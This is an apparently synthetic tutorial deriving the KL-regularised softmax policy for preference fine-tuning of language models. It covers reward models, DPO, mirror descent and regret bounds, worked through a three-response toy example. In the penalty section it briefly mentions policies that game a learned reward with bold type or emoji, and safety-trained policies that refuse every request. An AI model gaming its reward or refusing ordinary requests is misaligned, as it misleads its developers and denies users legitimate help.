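# Softmax policy updates under a learned reward or preference model: derivation, mirror descent and performance bounds

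## Policies, learned scores and the KL penalty

A softmax policy update changes the probabilities with which a system chooses among its options. It multiplies each option's old probability by the exponential of a score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Its most important use today is in fine-tuning language models on human feedback, where the options are possible answers to a question and the score estimates how good people would judge each answer to be. Developers train for high scores while keeping the model close to the one they started from, and the softmax rule follows from that trade-off.

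The first theoretical question is which policy is best, given a score and a penalty for departing from the starting model. Because the score is an estimate fitted to a limited number of human judgements, the second question is how much worse the policy computed from it is than the policy computed from the true score.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt, x, is the text that a user submits, and a response, y, is the text that comes back. A policy, π, is a language model's assignment of probabilities to every possible response, where π(y|x) is the probability of answering x with y. The model builds a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of the theory, however, treats the whole response as a single choice. This setting is called a contextual bandit, in which the learner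 sees a context, makes one choice, and receives feedback only on that choice.

Training starts from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made theirs by fine-tuning GPT-3 on hired labellers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The full procedure produced InstructGPT, its best-known early example.

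A toy case with one prompt and three possible responses is enough to put numbers on most of what follows.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The reference policy gives the worst response half the time and the best one a fifth of the time, so its average true reward is 0.43. The learned reward, in the last column, is the only reward the trainer sees. It ranks the responses correctly but understates the gaps between them. A's learned reward is 0.1 too high and C's is 0.2 too low.

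### Where the score comes from

The score f(x, y) is a number assigned to each response. Sometimes a program computes it, for instance by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that training on such checks and training on human preferences share one objective and differ only in the source of the reward. Estimation becomes a problem when the score has to come from people.

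One way to collect data for a reward model is to ask people to rate responses. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's HelpSteer project, whose labellers score each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. Ratings simplify the theory because each one is a noisy measurement of the reward itself. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, so labellers picked the best of four responses instead. These choices were also noisy, and on two of the tasks the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

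Turning such choices into a score requires an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a reward r(x, y) for each response and sets

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one, and as the gap grows, the probability of preferring the one with the higher reward approaches 1. The same formula follows from a model of the judge described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). In this model, each response has a hidden reward, random Gumbel noise is added to it at every comparison, and the judge picks the response with the larger total.

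The developer fits the reward model, a neural network, by logistic regression on reward differences. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the recorded comparisons, which maximises the probability of the observed choices under the model. Ouyang and colleagues did this with labellers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

In the toy case, C beats A with probability σ(0.7), about 67%, under the true rewards and σ(0.4), about 60%, under the learned rewards. The gap between these probabilities reaches twice the standard error only after roughly 180 comparisons of that one pair. A real dataset rarely has more than a handful of comparisons for any prompt, so the reward model has to generalise from other prompts. Errors of the size in the table are therefore not unusual.

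Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes no reward difference and hence no preference probability. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, however many comparisons are collected. This is harmless for training because the constant doesn't affect which policy is chosen either.

Bradley-Terry has a more serious limitation. It gives each response a single numerical reward, so if response 2 usually beats 1, and 1 usually beats 3, then 2 must usually beat 3. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three equal groups of people. The first always prefers response 2 to 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, the third always prefers 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. For a person picked at random, 2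 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each with probability 2/3. No assignment of rewards can reproduce that cycle. The cycle comes from pooling the groups, since no single group has cyclic preferences. The example therefore doesn't depend on whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, which psychologists have debated since the 1950s.

The general preference model does not use a reward. It assigns a win probability P(y beats y′ | x) to every pair of responses, and the only requirement is that P(y beats y′ | x) and P(y′ beats y | x) sum to 1. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which these probabilities come from a reward. The general model has many more quantities to learn. A thousand responses to one prompt have 499,500 pairwise probabilities but only 999 independent reward differences.

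Given a fixed opponent policy π′, a general preference model also yields a score f(x, y), the probability that y beats a response drawn from π′. In the toy case, with the reference policy as the opponent and the true Bradley-Terry probabilities, the scores are about 0.44 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.61 for C. As long as the opponent stays fixed, everything about rewards also applies to these win probabilities. If the opponent adapts too, the target becomes the equilibrium of a game.

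### Why the score needs a penalty

The policy that maximises the average score alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt. In the toy case this means always answering C, which looks attractive, but in practice maximising the score alone causes two problems.

The first problem is that the score has errors, and maximising it favours responses whose scores are too high. Human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that fill their answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward favours them. The second problem is that even an accurate score may capture only part of what people want. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a policy maximising a reward for safety tends to refuse every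 request. A policy that gives a single fixed answer per prompt also lacks the variety that users expect from a generative model.

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π_ref. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

with natural logarithms. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the log of how much more probable each response has become. It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. For a language model the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so training code can compute the penalty token by token.

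The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The penalty here is an average over the new policy's responses, so it is large for a policy that often gives responses the reference almost never gives, and infinite for one that gives responses the reference never gives. The penalty for dropping a response that the reference often gives is much smaller. For example, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61, from the reference. With the arguments swapped, the divergence would be infinite, because the reference gives A and B, which the new policy never does. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) analyses both orders, but training uses the one written here.

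Score and penalty together make the objective:

J(π) = E[f] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is over responses drawn from π, and when there are many prompts, J also averages over the prompts. The number η is the inverse temperature. When η is small, the KL penalty is heavy and keeps the policy near the reference. As η grows, the objective approaches plain maximisation of the score.

With η = 2 and the true rewards, the reference policy has J = 0.43 and no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.80, so J is only 0.10, much lower than with no training at all. It overtakes the reference once η passes about 3.4. A moderate shift, to probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, gives a reward of 0.57 and a penalty of 0.06, so J is 0.51.

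Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty does not correct the reward model, and if that model is wrong about responses the reference policy already gives often, the penalty does little to stop training from amplifying the mistake. Staying close to the reference policy in KL also does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and still saw performance fall on several public language benchmarks, though they greatly reduced the drop by mixing in further training on ordinary text.

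### A warning about symbols

Papers use different letters for the weight on the penalty. Many write it as β, which is 1/η here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does this, and much of the applied work follows its notation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses η as above. Others swap the two letters.

| Work | Weight on the KL term | Value in the toy case |
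|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | 1/η | η = 2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues | β | β = 0.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | η | η = 0.5 |
| Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh | 1/β | β = 2 |

Confusing the temperature with its inverse is easy and can cause large errors, because some of the bounds contain exponentials of the inverse temperature. If the inverse temperature is 2, a reader who uses the temperature instead gets e^0.5 rather than e², and the discrepancy grows quickly at the larger inverse temperatures common in practice.

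### Where the pieces came from

The softmax update is older than language models. Around 1990 Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk developed methods for combining the advice of many experts by shrinking each expert's weight exponentially in its past losses. This became the exponential-weights method of online learning. In reinforcement learning, Sham Kakade's 2001 natural policy gradient gives the same multiplicative step when the policy has a separate softmax parameter for every action. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-penalised objective to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Building on earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 using the penalty and a reward model learned from human choices. After training with 5,000 human comparisons on a style task, people preferred the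 tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. InstructGPT used the same method at much larger scale in 2022, and a year later Rafailov and colleagues showed how to fit the policy to comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as now one stage among several, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Sharp performance bounds came last, beginning with Zhao and colleagues' 2024 analysis.

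### Measuring what is lost

The developer maximises J with the learned score in place of the true one, but the policy's quality depends on J with the true score. The gap is the regularised suboptimality:

SubOpt(π) = max J(π′) − J(π),

where the maximum is over all policies π′ and both terms use the true score. In the toy case the highest attainable J is about 0.510. The reference policy therefore falls short by 0.080, always answering C by 0.414, and the 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 mixture by only 0.002.

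Ordinary suboptimality ignores the KL penalty and measures how far a policy's average reward falls below that of the best single response. This reverses the ranking, since always answering C has zero suboptimality and the mixture has 0.33. A bound on the regularised gap therefore does not guarantee that the policy nearly always gives the best response. Bounds on the two gaps measure different things and should not be compared directly.

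When learning proceeds in rounds, with fresh feedback and a new policy each time, regret is the sum of the suboptimalities over the rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average policy is approaching the best one. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to find a policy that is, with high probability, within ε of the best value. For ordinary suboptimality, this number typically grows like 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the data needed. Zhao and colleagues proved that with the KL penalty, and a reference policy that samples the responses well enough, it grows only like 1/ε once ε is small.

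## Deriving the softmax policy from the penalised objective

For a prompt with a finite set of possible responses, the policy that maximises J has an exact formula:

π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(ηf(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(ηf(x, y)).

This is the softmax policy, also called the Gibbs policy. The numerator is the response's weight, and the normalising constant Z is the sum of the weights. A policy's behaviour on one prompt doesn't constrain its behaviour on another, so maximising J for each prompt separately also maximises its average over prompts. The derivations below therefore fix one prompt and omit x from the notation.

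### By Lagrange multipliers

The probabilities must sum to one. Attach a multiplier λ to that constraint and differentiate

Σ_y π(y)f(y) − (1/η) Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ(1 − Σ_y π(y))

with respect to each π(y). Setting the derivative to zero gives

f(y) − (1/η)(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) − λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(ηf(y)) · exp(−1 − ηλ).

The last factor is the same for every response, so it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. The probabilities need no separate constraint to keep them positive, because the derivative of J grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* completes the proof using the strict concavity of J in π, which makes this stationary point the only maximum.

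Rearranging the stationarity condition shows what the optimum balances. For every response,

f(y) − (1/η) log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y)) = (1/η) log Z.

The left side is the response's net score, meaning its score minus its share of the penalty. If one response had a higher net score than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise J. In the toy case, with η = 2 and the true rewards, A scores 0.2 and gains 0.31 because it has become less probable. C scores 0.9 and loses 0.39 because it has become more probable. A, B and C all have a net score of 0.51.

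The full calculation for the true and the learned rewards is short.

| Response | Weight, true reward | Probability | Weight, learned reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.746 | 0.269 | 0.911 | 0.359 |
| B | 0.815 | 0.294 | 0.815 | 0.321 |
| C | 1.210 | 0.437 | 0.811 | 0.320 |
| Total (Z) | 2.77 | 1 | 2.54 | 1 |

C has the highest learned reward, but the resulting policy gives it a slightly lower probability than either of the other two answers. At this temperature, the differences in learned reward are too small to outweigh the reference policy's bias towards A.

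B's learned reward is exactly right, but its probability is still off because the errors on A and C change Z. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds (1/η) log Z, which is 0.510 under the true rewards and 0.466 under the learned ones. B's reward is 0.5, so B loses a little probability under the true rewards and gains a little under the learned ones.

### By an identity in the KL divergence

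The second proof needs no calculus, and it also gives the exact cost of using any other policy. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives ηf(y) = log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z. Substituting this for the score in J, for an arbitrary policy π, gives

J(π) = (1/η) log Z + (1/η) E_π[log(π_f/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)]

= (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π_f).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_f (Gibbs' inequality). So π_f is the unique maximiser, and the maximum of J is (1/η) log Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove the closed form this way.

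The identity is much older than its use in language models. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the finite case to an exercise that Kullback published in 1959 and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan in 1976, and notes that Zellner rediscovered the result in statistics in 1988. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) uses it to bound the error of randomised predictors. In that setting, the options are predictors instead of responses, and the score is the negative training error.

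When f is the true score, the identity turns regularised suboptimality into a distance:

SubOpt(π) = (1/η) KL(π‖π_f).

This equality holds however π was obtained. Its divergence is measured from π to the optimal policy, whereas the divergence in the penalty is measured from π to the reference policy. In the toy case, the reference policy has a divergence of 0.159 from the optimum, and halving that gives the loss of 0.080 found earlier by direct calculation. Always answering C has a divergence of log(1/0.437), or 0.829, and a loss of 0.414. The policy computed from the learned rewards has a divergence of 0.032 and a loss of 0.016. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the multi-step version, in which the divergences add up along the path.

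### What the formula implies

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies each weight, and hence Z, by exp(ηc). The factor cancels, so the policy stays the same. J rises by c for every policy, so suboptimality doesn't change either. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is therefore harmless. The scale does affect the policy, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling η. A reward model that overstates every gap between scores thus produces a more extreme policy at the same nominal temperature.

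Changing η moves the policy between the reference and the top-scoring response. With the true rewards:

| η | A | B | C | Highest attainable J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.310 | 0.308 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.294 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.971 | 0.742 |
| very large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 |

The last column starts at the reference policy's average reward and rises towards the maximum reward, which is why (1/η) log Z is often called a soft maximum. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limiting policy divides its probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

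*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a bound on how fast this concentration happens. Suppose the best response has reference probability p and leads every other response by at least Δ. Then

π_f(best) ≥ p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−ηΔ)).

In the toy case, p is 0.2 and Δ is 0.4. The bound guarantees C a probability of at least 99% once η reaches about 15, though the true threshold is about 12.6. If the reference gave C only once in a million responses, the same guarantee would need η of about 46. The required η grows logarithmically as the best response becomes rarer and in inverse proportion to its lead Δ, so it is more sensitive to a small lead than to rarity.

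Now suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1, as win probabilities do. Then exp(ηf(y)) lies between 1 and exp(η). So does Z, which is an average of such terms under the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−η) ≤ π_f(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(η) for every response the reference can give.

Wu and colleagues base their analysis on this bounded likelihood ratio. The bound holds for any score in that range, so the policies computed from the estimated score and the true score both stay within a known factor of the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because its optimal policy may be deterministic and the ratio between two deterministic policies can be infinite. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) adds that KL(π_f‖π_ref) is at most η, so the penalty term is at most 1.

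The bound loosens quickly as η grows. At η = 2 the factor is about 7.4, while the actual ratios in the toy case range from 0.54 to 2.18. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which gives η = 10 and a factor of about 22,000. A guarantee that a response has become at most 22,000 times more common rules out very little, unless the response was extremely rare to begin with.

A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability after the softmax update, whatever its score. Zhao notes that neural language models seldom assign exactly zero probability to anything, but that the probability of a whole response can be astronomically small. In practice, the effect is similar. With scores between 0 and 1 and η = 10, a response that the reference produces once in a billion times can rise to at most about one in 45,000. Because the update only reweights the reference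 policy's responses, a good answer that the reference almost never produces needs either a large η or a better reference to become likely.

### Recovering the score from the policy

The formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the score gives

f(y) = (1/η) log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y)) + (1/η) log Z,

where the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Applied to the toy policy computed from the learned rewards, the log-ratio term comes to −0.166 for A, 0.034 for B and 0.234 for C. These are the learned rewards 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each lowered by 0.466.

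Direct preference optimisation rests on this inversion. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability that y beats y′ depends only on the difference of their rewards, and log Z cancels from that difference because both responses answer the same prompt:

P(y beats y′) = σ( (1/η) log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y)) − (1/η) log(π_f(y′)/π_ref(y′)) ).

The right side contains two policies and no reward. A developer can therefore replace π_f with the model being trained and adjust that model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, without computing Z, a sum over all possible responses.

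Rafailov and colleagues show that if the reference policy gives every response positive probability, any reward can be written as (1/η) log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, for exactly one policy π. The method can therefore represent every reward up to that constant.

Conversely, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is the optimal policy for some score, namely its own log ratio. The softmax form alone is therefore no evidence that a policy is good. It is informative only when something limits the score, such as a known range or a fit to data.

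### The Bayesian reading

The softmax formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(ηf) stands in for the likelihood, and Z is the total probability of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the analogy literal by defining an event, "this response is acceptable", that has probability exp(ηf(y)) given response y. (They fix η = 1 and absorb it into the reward.) A probability cannot exceed 1, so the scores must be zero or below, which can be arranged for any bounded scores by subtracting a constant. Conditioning the reference policy on the event gives exactly π_f. For example, if the score is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and η = 1, the softmax policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

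In the toy case, subtracting 0.9 from the true rewards gives acceptance probabilities of 0.25 for A, 0.45 for B and 1 for C. Drawing responses from the reference and accepting each with its probability keeps about 46% of draws. The accepted responses are A, B and C in the proportions 0.269, 0.294 and 0.437, which match the optimal policy without any training.

The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. Fine-tuning is one way to sample, and filtering at the time of use is another. In Bayesian terms, ηJ(π) is a lower bound on the log evidence log Z, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference, the search for the closest available approximation to a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same equivalence for agents, with a whole trajectory in place of a single response.

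Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that maximising reward without a divergence term makes models degenerate, whereas methods that minimise a different divergence work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Their argument concerns which description is more illuminating. Both descriptions lead to the same optimal policy, so theorems about π_f hold under either.

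The analogy also doesn't capture uncertainty about a learned score. The factor exp(ηf) is not the probability of observed data, and the developer chooses η. The "posterior" is a distribution over responses, and it does not show how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, so that uncertainty has to be represented separately. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view so far offers little help in choosing settings such as the penalty weight, and that it does not explain why average reward rises during training roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

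### Reversing the KL divergence

All of this depends on the order of the arguments in the penalty. With KL(π_ref‖π), usually called the forward KL, the Lagrange calculation gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (η(λ − f(y))).

Here λ must exceed the highest score, or some probabilities would be negative (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026). In general no simple formula gives λ, so one has to search for the value at which the probabilities sum to one. The expression for suboptimality as a KL divergence to the optimum also no longer holds.

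In the toy case at η = 2, the forward-KL optimum is 0.275, 0.246 and 0.479, which is close to the softmax policy. At η = 10 it is 0.069, 0.071 and 0.860, so A is about thirty times as probable as under the softmax policy. Under the forward KL, a response's probability is roughly inversely proportional to the shortfall in its score, whereas under the softmax it falls exponentially with the shortfall.

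To describe this contrast, researchers call the forward KL mass-covering and the usual, reverse KL mode-seeking. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) states that a policy trained with the reverse KL may give zero probability to responses that the reference policy can produce. By the softmax formula, the exact optimum gives all such responses positive probability when scores are finite, though some of these probabilities can be negligible.

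The forward KL gives up the bounded likelihood ratio, even though "mass-covering" sounds like the cautious choice. Suppose the reference almost always gives a response with score 0, and once in a million times gives one with score 1. At η = 2, the softmax policy raises the probability of the rare response to about seven in a million, while the forward optimum raises it to about one half. The forward penalty grows only when the policy lowers the probability of the reference's usual responses. Halving that probability adds about 0.35 to the penalty, while the expected score rises by 0.5. This is a serious weakness with a learned score, because the reward model is least likely to have data on responses the reference rarely gives.

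There is little experimental evidence on which penalty works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares both when training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematical reasoning. The reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than is useful for mathematics. That explanation might not apply to tasks such as creative writing, where variety is part of the goal.

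### Several reference policies

A developer may want to stay close to more than one model, for instance one tuned for medicine and one for conversation. The natural penalty is a weighted average of the divergences, Σ_i α_i KL(π‖π_i), with weights that sum to one. Collecting the logarithms turns this into a single divergence, up to a constant, from the weighted geometric mean of the references:

π(y) ∝ π_1(y)^α₁ · π_2(y)^α₂ ⋯ exp(ηf(y)).

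*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves this exact solution, where earlier work had only an approximation. Every property derived above still holds with the normalised geometric mean as the reference policy. With forward KL penalties, the weighted arithmetic mean of the references replaces the geometric mean.

The two averages differ when one reference gives a response zero probability and another does not. If we add to the toy case a second reference that never answers A and divides its probability equally between B and C, the equally weighted geometric mean gives A zero probability. The optimal policy under the true rewards is then 0.355 for B and 0.645 for C. A would never appear even if it had the highest score of the three, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The ordinary average gives A a starting probability of 0.25, since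 it is nonzero for any response that at least one reference can give.

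## Repeating the update: mirror descent

The softmax formula solves the problem for one score and one reference policy. In practice, the score often changes during training. A developer may collect new comparisons of the current model's responses and refit the reward model, or the score may be the probability of beating an opponent that is also improving. The policy then needs a series of updates, each starting from the previous policy instead of the original reference.

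A mirror-descent step makes one such update. Given the current policy π_t, the current score f_t and a step size α, the next policy π_{t+1} is the one that maximises

α E_π[f_t] − KL(π‖π_t).

Apart from a factor of α, this is the objective J with π_t as the reference and α as the inverse temperature. The softmax formula therefore gives the answer at once:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(αf_t(y)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(αf_t(y)).

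Each step multiplies the previous weights, so the scores add up in the exponent. After T steps from a starting policy π_1,

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) exp(α(f_1(y) + … + f_T(y))).

The order of the scores makes no difference. If the score stays fixed, T steps of size α have the same effect as one step of size αT. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this by induction. Starting from the reference policy, either one step of size η or ten steps of size η/10 gives the softmax policy π_f exactly.

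Without a further penalty, the number of steps acts as the inverse temperature. In the toy case with the true rewards, two steps of size 1 reach the optimum for η = 2. If the updates continue, C has a probability of 97% after ten steps, and in the limit the policy always answers C.

### The mirror map and its divergence

Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to the current point. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the probabilities is just the list of scores, so this method would add αf_t(y) to each probability and then move to the nearest valid distribution. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, does the addition in different coordinates. It takes a strictly convex function h, called the mirror map, converts the current point to the coordinates ∇h(π), adds αf_t there, and converts back. (The word "descent" has stuck even when the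 aim is to maximise.)

For policies, the usual mirror map is the negative entropy, h(π) = Σ_y π(y) log π(y). Its gradient is log π(y) + 1, so the new coordinates are log-probabilities plus a constant. Adding αf_t to a log-probability multiplies the probability by exp(αf_t), and dividing by Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one again.

The mirror map also determines how the method measures distance. The Bregman divergence of h is

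D(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ⟨∇h(q), p − q⟩,

which is the height of h at p above the tangent drawn at q. With the negative entropy, the terms collapse to KL(p‖q). With half the sum of squares as the mirror map, D is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the step becomes ordinary projected gradient ascent. Chelu and Precup (2024), in *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent*, explain why the two descriptions agree. Adding in the new coordinates and then projecting gives the same point as a single maximisation with D as the penalty.

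In the toy case with α = 1 and the true rewards, one step from the reference with the Euclidean mirror map gives probabilities of 0.167, 0.267 and 0.567. A second step reduces A's probability to exactly zero, which a KL step can never do.

Choosing between the KL and Euclidean mirror maps makes little difference to the known speed of convergence. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, proves the same 1/T rate for both, and the Euclidean version allows a slightly wider range of step sizes. The case for KL in language models rests instead on how the update treats rare responses. A Euclidean step adds probability according to score alone, so a garbled response that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples would gain as much as a common response with the same score. A reward model's scores are least reliable for garbled text.

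### Exponential weights and the natural policy gradient

The step is the same as the exponential-weights method of online learning, with responses in place of experts and rewards in place of losses. van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, distinguish two ways to run it. One multiplies the latest policy by the exponential of the latest score. The other, follow-the-regularised-leader, goes back to the starting policy each time and uses the sum of all the scores so far. The two give identical policies when the step size is constant but differ when it changes. If it drops from 2 to 1 after the first score, the exponent is 2f_1 + f_2 under the first method and f_1 + f_2 under the second, because the second method applies the new step size to the old scores too. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*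 (2026) adds Bayes' rule to these equivalent methods, which is consistent with the Bayesian reading of the softmax formula.

The same step also arises from gradient ascent on the parameters of a policy. Suppose each response has its own parameter θ(y), with π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). This is a tabular softmax policy. The gradient of the expected score with respect to θ(y) is

π(y)(f(y) − f̄), where f̄ is the policy's average score.

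The factor π(y) makes the gradient tiny for a rare response, even one with a high score. Kakade's natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters change. For this policy the matrix is diag(π) − ππᵀ, and multiplying it by the list of scores gives the gradient, π(y)(f(y) − f̄). The matrix has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every parameter leaves the policy unchanged, so the method uses a pseudoinverse. This recovers the scores up to a constant that normalisation removes. The natural-gradient step is θ(y) → θ(y) + αf(y), which multiplies each probability by exp(αf(y)) before normalisation.

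*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this equivalence for sequential decisions, where the same step runs separately in each state and uses long-run values as the scores.

The two gradients can move the probability of the best response in opposite directions. Under exact mirror descent with a fixed score, this probability never falls, because the best response's score is at least as high as the average. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which plain gradient ascent raises the average reward at every step, but the probability of the best response collapses because the probability of a good and more common response grows faster. Training then stalls for a very long time.

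For small steps, the change in each probability is approximately α times π(y)(f(y) − f̄). As α shrinks to zero, the sequence of policies approaches a smooth path that satisfies

dπ(y)/dt = π(y)(f(y) − f̄).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness above the average. The equation predicts that a step of size 0.1 from the toy reference lowers A by 0.0115 and raises C by 0.0094. The exact step lowers A by the same amount to four decimal places and raises C by 0.0095.

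### The regret bound

With scores that change, no single policy need be the best in every round, so the analysis compares the learner with one fixed policy u. The learner commits to π_t, then sees a score between 0 and 1 for every response. The scores may depend on anything that has happened so far, including the learner's own policies. The regret is the total by which u would have outscored the learner. It counts plain scores with no KL penalty, so it differs from the sum of regularised suboptimalities. For every u,

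Σ_t (E_u[f_t] − E_{π_t}[f_t]) ≤ KL(u‖π_1)/α + αT/8.

The proof tracks the distance from u to the current policy. Taking logarithms in the update gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = αf_t(y) − log Z_t, and averaging over responses drawn from u gives

KL(u‖π_t) − KL(u‖π_{t+1}) = αE_u[f_t] − log Z_t.

The next ingredient is an upper bound on log Z_t. As a function of α, log Z_t starts at zero with slope E_{π_t}[f_t]. Its second derivative is the variance of f_t under the policy that a step of that size would produce. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so integrating twice gives

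log Z_t ≤ αE_{π_t}[f_t] + α²/8.

This is Hoeffding's lemma. Putting the two lines together,

α(E_u[f_t] − E_{π_t}[f_t]) ≤ KL(u‖π_t) − KL(u‖π_{t+1}) + α²/8.

Summing this over T rounds cancels every intermediate divergence and leaves KL(u‖π_1) − KL(u‖π_{T+1}). Since KL(u‖π_{T+1}) is nonnegative, we can drop it from the upper bound. Dividing by α completes the proof.

Whenever u outscores the learner by more than α/8, the learner's policy moves closer to u. The divergence starts at KL(u‖π_1) and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove a more general version for continuous sets of options and shrinking step sizes. A lemma in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) covers other mirror maps and gives the same bound here once the scores are shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2.

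The step size trades one term against the other. Small steps take a long time to reach a good policy, and large ones overreact to the latest score. The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

α = √(8K/T), with regret at most √(KT/2), where K = KL(u‖π_1).

With three responses and a uniform starting policy, no policy is further than log 3, about 1.10, from the start, so K = log 3 works for every u. For T = 1000, this gives α of about 0.094 and a regret of at most about 23.4, or 0.023 per round. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on regret per round. Doubling or halving α raises the bound by only 25%, but changing α by a factor of ten in either direction makes the bound about five times as large.

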